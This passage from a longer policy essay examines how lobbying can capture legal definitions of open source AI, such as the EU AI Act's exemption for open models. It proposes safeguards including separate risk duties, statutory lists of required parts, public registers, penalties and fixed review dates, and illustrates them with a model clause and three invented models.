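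Newspapers and other owners of training data should want a definition that requires developers to name their sources but not to release the text. If sources are named, a newspaper can find out whether Sardinha's developer used its articles and ask for payment. But if developers must publish the data itself, the newspaper may refuse to license its archive to anyone who wants the open source label. European publishers and artists' groups campaigned for transparency about training data while the AI Act was under negotiation, and even open developers must publish a summary of their training content. The summary also serves the public, so the campaign is not proof of capture.

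Closed developers would gain if the White House extended its review to open-weight models, but that wouldn't prove capture, because there are serious safety reasons to test models that developers can't recall after release. The case for capture would be stronger with evidence that closed developers had drafted the change and that officials had ignored less burdensome ways to get the same safety benefit.

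Accusations of capture are also a lobbying tool, and Wei and colleagues doubt that some of the companies making them are sincere. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* notes that scholars have not found an objective way to identify capture, because the usual definitions depend on what someone thinks the public interest is. A company that calls a strict definition "captured" should meet the same standard of proof as a campaigner who calls a loose one "captured".

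### When loosening is honest

Defenders of looser definitions can argue that officials may defeat a rule's purpose by refusing to adapt it as the world changes. The Commission's tenfold increase in its lower compute threshold is a plausible example. Under Stigler's method, the gain to small open developers would look suspicious on its own. Carpenter and Moss would first ask whether the change moved the rule away from its purpose. It seems to have moved the rule closer to its purpose, because the original threshold was based partly on research models that the Act was not meant to cover.

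A harder case would be a rise in the upper threshold, which the Commission can amend. Suppose that in 2028 dozens of ordinary models pass 10^25 operations and the most dangerous ones are far above it. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would restore the exemption to several large open models and save their developers a lot of money, and those developers would almost certainly have lobbied for it. The change could still be right if models between the two figures no longer posed systemic risks. If some of them still posed such risks, the same lobbying would look much worse.

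Industry lobbying can also improve a rule, because companies know things that officials don't. An open source developer may be the first to notice that a condition is impossible to meet or that it penalises a harmless safety clause. A regulator that ignored all such advice would be harder to capture but would write worse rules.

Carpenter and Moss call capture weak when the rule still leaves the public better off than no rule would, and strong when the public would be better off without the rule. The exemption may still be worth keeping even if the AI Office accepts a few licences it should have rejected. Abolishing it would make universities that publish everything do the paperwork again, while the companies with doubtful licences could easily afford to comply.

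## How to write a definition that is hard to capture

Companies lobby over a definition when winning is worth more than the lobbying costs. Drafters can therefore make the exemption less valuable, the wording harder to change, or false claims riskier. No AI law has included all of the safeguards below, so much of the evidence for them comes from other fields.

### Waiving only what openness provides

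For each duty, drafters can ask whether publishing a model gives officials and customers the same information the duty would. If so, the law can drop the duty for open models. Otherwise the duty stays, and a company that stretches the definition gains very little.

AB 412, a California copyright bill, comes close to this. Kazeeva (2026) explains in *Perspectives for Open Source AI* that the bill would require AI developers to answer copyright owners who ask how their works have been used. It exempts developers who trained only on datasets that they publish free of charge, presumably because owners can check the data themselves. A developer that keeps its data secret doesn't qualify for this exemption, whatever it calls its model. Publishing the data is an imperfect substitute for answering owners, since a photographer may not know how to search several terabytes of files. In June 2026 the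 bill still faced strong opposition from California's technology sector.

The AI Act does less well, because it also waives the file on training and testing and the requirement that foreign developers have a representative in the EU, whom officials can contact when something goes wrong. Published weights can't replace either. Kazeeva considers the waiver for representatives the most significant in the Act and attributes it to lobbying by Big Tech. Cost may also explain it, since a volunteer in Brazil could hardly pay for a representative in Brussels.

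However, narrow waivers give developers little reason to open their models. Open Future's *A Frankenstein-like approach* already describes the AI Act's exemption as quite limited, because it covers only transparency and documentation that should be good practice anyway. Kazeeva wants the EU to offer more, including relief from liability and lower taxes. Such benefits might produce more open models, but they would also give developers much more to gain from a loose definition.

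In *Europe and Open Source AI*, Baker (2026), a co-founder of the Mozilla project, suggests making the OSI's definition the minimum for public funding. Projects that reach higher grades of the Linux Foundation's framework, or meet the Digital Public Goods Alliance's standard, would get more money and computing time. With graded rewards, a dispute over one clause would move a developer up or down a step instead of deciding everything. But if the minimum decides who can apply for a €10 million grant, meeting it would be worth far more than an exemption from the AI Act's paperwork, and companies would lobby the OSI harder.

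### Keeping risk duties separate from the licence

Lawmakers can base safety duties on a model's capabilities or training compute, regardless of its licence. The AI Act and California's SB 53 do this with compute thresholds, but under the White House framework that Ramkumar described, whether the government tests a model's hacking abilities depends on whether the model is classed as "open".

*Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes the dilemma that arises when one definition has to serve both purposes. If officials interpret "open source" strictly, most well-known open-weight models fall outside the exemption, and their developers may stop releasing them. If officials interpret it loosely, dangerous models may escape scrutiny. The paper overstates the first danger, because a developer whose model loses the AI Act's exemption only has to write the ordinary documentation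 and doesn't take on the systemic-risk duties. And where capability decides the risk duties, a loose reading of the licence means the public gets less information, but it doesn't exempt dangerous models from testing.

Industry lobbyists then try to change the threshold. In 2025 they were asking the EU to raise its compute threshold to 10^26. Because distillation can keep a capable model under such a threshold, regulators also need the power to designate individual models below it, as the European Commission can.

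This safeguard burdens large open developers most, and some common duties don't suit them. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* points out that these developers can't see or control what people do with downloaded copies of a model. Drafters can deal with most of this by requiring work that developers can finish before release, such as tests for dangerous abilities, and leaving monitoring to whoever later runs the model as a service.

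### Listing the parts in the law itself

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a catalogue of ways to get around the AI Act, warns that firms could restructure their work as open source projects while sharing little, for example by withholding documentation or putting the model behind a sign-up form. *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (2025) adds that such cases are hard to identify while people disagree about what openness means. If the law lists the parts that a developer must publish, an official only has to check that each file is there and opens.

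Each part on the list should have a purpose. The Danish think tank DataEthics summarises four given by Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, who run the Radboud index. The public needs information to analyse risks, assessors need it for audits, scientists need it to reproduce results, and end users need it to settle legal liability. A part that serves none of these purposes only adds to the developer's work.

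Careless wording can defeat the purpose of a list of requirements. Version 3.0 of a model AI law by Chinese experts, published in June 2025, would be the first statute to define open source AI if China adopted it. According to Kazeeva, it requires developers to release the weights with "appropriately disclosed training datasets", complete descriptions of the parameters, or safety and compliance documents. Because of the "or", a developer could publish a safety report and keep its training data secret. Kazeeva defends this flexibility because the draft also requires openness to make models easier to reuse, run locally and modify. A stated purpose helps judges interpret a list, but when most of the list is optional, officials end up deciding case by case which models qualify.

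Somebody can change the list wherever it appears. The Commission put its test in guidelines, which it can revise without a vote. Kazeeva recommends amending the AI Act to include a precise definition based on the latest version of the OSAID. If that means whichever version is current, the OSI's board could change European law by revising the OSAID. Lawmakers could avoid this by naming version 1.0 or copying its words into the Act.

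A statute can also forbid officials to relax the list. Congress set a strong precedent when it wrote the organic board's veto over new synthetics into law. The statute should also forbid officials to add conditions, because a closed developer could otherwise lobby for extra ones until hardly any rival qualified. These limits would make changes slow. The Digital Omnibus, which lawmakers treated as urgent, took about eight months from proposal to law, and a small developer with a harmless but forbidden licence term would have to wait at least that long. The legislature could still relax its own requirements, as Congress did for organic food in 2005, but the vote would be public.

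### The people who keep and change the wording

A custodian can limit how much money it takes from any one company. A limit of 10% of the OSI's estimated sponsorship income in 2023 would have capped each sponsor at roughly $36,600, little more than a third of the top sponsorship level. It wouldn't reduce influence through staff time, which mattered more in the OSI's drafting groups, and a small charity might struggle to replace the money. Public funding could fill the gap, though governments also have interests in the wording. Open Future's *Beyond Open Source* (2026) argues that Europe may need a new kind of institution to look after shared digital resources. Such an institution would be a natural custodian for the definition of open source AI, though Open Future didn't propose this.

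Reserved seats or votes, like those of the American organic board and the Forest Stewardship Council, are a second limit. Neither was enough on its own, because the timber industry backed a rival label and the agriculture department reversed the organic board's default without changing any seats. A law that relies on a custodian should therefore also set how many votes a change needs and what happens if a vote fails.

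Outsiders also need to know who asked for each change. The Council presidency's report on the AI Act deal doesn't explain where the open source exception for models came from. One of the few clues is in the forum thread *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules*, where the OSI's policy analyst writes that in an earlier job with the EU he was "responsible for creating an exemption for Open Source AI". He doesn't say which of the Act's exemptions he means. An official can properly go on to work for a charity, but people who want to know what lawmakers intended, or how independent the OSI is, shouldn't have to find this out from a forum.

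Officials could publish each draft with a log of who proposed each change and why. A 1993 executive order in the United States required a limited version of this. Agencies had to identify the changes they made to a draft rule after sending it to the White House for review, and which of them the White House had suggested. A log for the Commission's 2025 guidelines would show who wanted developers to be able to sell premium versions. Companies could get around it by giving advice before the first draft or by speaking through a trade association. The log would also create extra work for officials and make some experts less frank.

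Publishing a draft helps people who have the time and skill to respond. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, describes recent California bills that assumed one company controls a product from development to use. Open source developers noticed that this assumption didn't fit their work and persuaded lawmakers to change the text without giving up its safety goals. He warns that this took technical and legal expertise that open source communities often lack. A government that publishes its drafts could also pay a few independent experts to read them.

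### Registers, checks and penalties

A public register would turn a vague claim into one that others can test. Anyone relying on the exemption would file a copy of the licence, the model's training compute and links to every required part. The entry would also include a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if someone alters the file. A company could then not rewrite an acceptable-use policy on its website unnoticed.

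The European Open Source AI Index is the nearest thing to such a register, but a small team of academics and community members maintains it, and companies have no duty to send them anything. Baker recommends that the AI Office, or the Commission's network of open source offices, issue guidance to ensure that systems claiming the exemption meet published criteria. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, would also make hosting platforms such as Hugging Face require a full model card and datasheet for every generative model, and remove models whose uploaders ignored a request to fix problems. Platforms can automatically check that a datasheet exists, but they can hardly judge whether it is true, and they earn money from having more models.

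Someone independent has to check a sample of companies' claims. In December 2025 Open Future reported that major AI companies were ignoring EU transparency rules on training data that they had signed commitments to follow. The Commission couldn't fine anyone until August 2026, so this is evidence of how companies behave when they can't be fined for breaking a rule.

Suppose a false claim saves a company *S* a year, and officials check a share *c* of all claims each year and catch every false one they check. A company that cares only about money will cheat unless the penalty *P* is greater than *S* / *c*. If the saving is €20,000 and officials check one claim in 20, a penalty above €400,000 is enough. If the saving is €5 million, the same rate of checking requires a penalty above €100 million. The AI Act caps the fine at €15 million for a company with a turnover of €500 million, so officials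 would have to check more than one claim in three to deter the same false claim. Protecting a valuable exemption therefore takes many inspectors as well as large fines.

The frauds that organic certifiers missed suggest that how inspectors are paid matters too. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues tested an alternative in a field experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India, published in 2013. They assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors gave far fewer false passes, and the factories cut their pollution. AI developers could pay into a similar pool, with a reduced fee for small developers.

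Penalties should distinguish lies from mistakes. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) notes that computer scientists find correct licensing on GitHub difficult. A lab that uploads the wrong licence file should get a month to correct it. But if everyone gets to correct violations without penalty, a company can cheat until someone catches it. It should at least have to write the documents it skipped, covering the whole period in which it broke the rules.

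### How often to reopen the text

Definitions can go out of date, as the folding-seat rule for light trucks did, and Baker expects the meaning of open source AI to remain unsettled for some time. The OSI has promised to evolve its definition "as technology and practices mature" (Open Source Initiative), which its board can interpret as it likes. A fixed date for reviewing the definition would tell everybody when to prepare and prevent a powerful company from choosing when the review happens.

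Each review also gives the losing side another chance. If a looser wording is worth €500,000 a year to a company, winning it is worth €1 million if the next review is two years away and €5 million if it is ten. Frequent reviews make each victory less valuable, but they also exhaust the defenders. A charity that spends two months of staff time on each review, at €10,000 a month, would spend €20,000 a decade on ten-yearly reviews and €100,000 on two-yearly ones. The company can treat its spending as an investment, while the charity has to raise the money again each time.

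When an exemption has a review date, what happens if nobody acts matters more than the date itself. Under American copyright law, the Librarian of Congress can allow people to break digital locks for purposes such as repair, but each permission expires after three years unless it is renewed. For a long time, users had to argue their case again each time. In 2018 the Copyright Office began renewing unopposed permissions through a short form.

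For AI, a narrow review every four years would be a reasonable compromise. It would cover only the list of parts, not the licence conditions or the purpose. The old text would stand unless the reviewers published evidence from the register that an item no longer worked. That would catch outdated details without reopening the whole definition to negotiation. The main risk is that a bad list would also survive by default, which is a good reason to keep the first one short.

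### A model clause and three models

The clause below is an illustration. It applies several of these safeguards to the AI Act's exemption for general-purpose models.

> **Illustrative rule for open general-purpose models**
>
> 1. A provider need not draw up separate documentation for authorities or customers if it publishes the following, free and without requiring registration:
>    - (a) the model's weights and architecture;
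>    - (b) the code for preparing the data and for training and running the model;
>    - (c) the name, source, size, date range and filtering of every training dataset;
>    - (d) the results of its tests of the model.
> 2. The licence for (a) and (b) must allow any person to use, study, modify and share them for any purpose. It may require only credit and the same terms for later versions.
> 3. Officials assess each version of a model separately. Selling other versions or services does not affect the result.
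> 4. Every duty that depends on a model's capabilities or training compute still applies.
> 5. Guidance may explain these conditions but may not add to them, remove them or relax them.

The list is longer than the Commission's because each item replaces part of a document that the clause waives. It requires facts about the data but not the data itself. The main reason to include those facts comes from a 2025 letter to the Commission, published by the Open Source Initiative, in which members of the European Parliament argued that small companies building on a model can't assess privacy, bias or copyright risks without information about code and training data. A list of facts is enough to assess those risks, and it is easier to check than the OSAID's standard of letting a skilled person build a "substantially equivalent" system.

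Turbot, Pike and Carp are three invented models, all trained with less than 10^25 operations. Turbot comes from a university, Pike from a large social media company and Carp from a start-up.

| Model | What the developer publishes | Terms | Verdict | Verdict if "person" becomes "individual" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turbot | Everything on the list, plus the training data | Apache 2.0 | Qualifies | Qualifies |
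| Pike | Everything on the list | Companies with over 100 million monthly users need permission | Fails | **Qualifies** |
| Carp | Everything on the list for the free version; nothing for Carp Pro | Apache 2.0 for the free version; customers pay for Carp Pro | Free version qualifies; Carp Pro fails | No change |

Pike fails under paragraph 2 because in European law a "person" can be a company, and some companies can't use Pike without permission. If an editor changes "any person" to "any individual", the paragraph covers only human beings. Every human being may use Pike, so on a plain reading it would then qualify. The change looks stylistic, and a tired negotiator could easily accept it. A published log with a name beside each edit is meant to catch such changes.

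Paragraph 3 settles the question about premium versions that the Commission's guidelines leave open. In Carp's case, the start-up has to write the usual documents for Carp Pro. It could still neglect the free version, but it would avoid only that version's paperwork.

The clause has at least one awkward result, since Apertus would probably fail because of its acceptable-use policy. An exception for safety terms would admit Apertus but also bring back vague judgments about which restrictions are reasonable. The OSI's policy analyst argues in the same forum thread that such policies are practically unenforceable once people run a model on their own machines, and that licences needn't repeat what the law already forbids. If that is right, Apertus's makers would lose little by dropping the policy. If they kept it, they would have to write documents, but they have already published most of the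 contents.

### The cost for small developers and the problem of change

To claim the exemption, a small developer would have to record every dataset, clean up its code and choose the right licence. If that takes two weeks, it costs about €5,000 at €10,000 a month. The exemption saves perhaps €20,000 a year, and less here because the developer must publish its test results anyway. Some small developers will find the exemption isn't worth claiming. They could write the ordinary documents instead, and many fall below the compute level at which any of these duties apply. Standard forms and a list of licences that qualify automatically would lower the cost.

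Naming the data also invites copyright claims, which worry a small laboratory more than paperwork does. Tarkowski's *Copyright challenges in open-source AI development in the European Union* proposes a legal right for research institutions to host and share training datasets for scientific checking, and protection for researchers who follow standard procedures in good faith. These measures would help the university behind Turbot but leave the start-up behind Carp exposed to claims.

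The second objection is that a fixed list will go out of date as the technology changes. Developers can already make a new model by averaging the weights of two existing ones, without any training. Such a model has no training code or data of its own, so it is unclear whether paragraph 1 requires nothing from its maker or requires the files of both original models. Baker doubts that research or policy work alone can settle a definition, and thinks it will take experience of building real systems. This is a good reason to put the list of parts in an annex that lawmakers can amend more easily, and to review it. It is a weaker argument against the licence conditions, because the freedoms to use, study, modify and share have changed little since they were written for software.

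### Having no exemption at all

Without an exemption, nobody would need to lobby over what qualifies for it. Atkinson makes the fullest case for having none. His main example is Ai2, the nonprofit behind the Olmo models, where he was a lawyer until January 2025. He argues that publishing a model doesn't make unlawful training lawful, and that nobody has shown open models to be more beneficial than closed ones, so developers of both should meet the same standards.

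Atkinson would keep a narrow safe harbour for research. To qualify, an institution would have to be a nonprofit whose main purpose is science, release its work only for non-commercial use, require later versions to carry the same terms, and admit only verified researchers. Others could ask a democratic body for an exemption. A model released on these terms would fail both the OSI's definition and the Commission's test, because both require that commercial use be allowed. Atkinson accepts that his approach could make open development prohibitively expensive.

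Many of his examples concern copyright, privacy and broken contracts, and they are weak arguments against the AI Act's exemption, which leaves the copyright duties in place and doesn't excuse anyone from privacy law. His demand for evidence is harder to answer, because people who want special treatment should be able to show what the public gets in return. Brookings (2022) gave the standard reply while the Act was still a draft. It warned that legal liability would discourage open development, and argued that regulating release was mostly unnecessary because the Act would already cover a model when someone used it for something like hiring. That reply is reasonable for ordinary models but not for the most capable ones, because they can help attackers who will never report how they use them.

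Abolishing the exemption would cost the university behind Turbot perhaps €20,000 a year and Pike's owner almost nothing by its standards. Lawmakers could reduce the burden on small developers by basing relief on size, as California partly does with its revenue threshold. Revenue is easier to check than openness, but companies can split themselves up to look small, so the law has to count the revenue of the whole corporate group.

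They could also let every developer, open or closed, meet a documentation duty by pointing to a public page with the information. Turbot's makers would then have little to write, and Pike's owner would get credit for what it publishes but not for calling the model open. Developers would lose a legal reason to choose a permissive licence, but the present exemption, worth €20,000 a year, hardly gives Pike's owner a reason to drop its user threshold. Ending the exemption in Washington would have a much larger effect, because open models that crossed the capability threshold would face the same tests as closed ones before anyone could download them.
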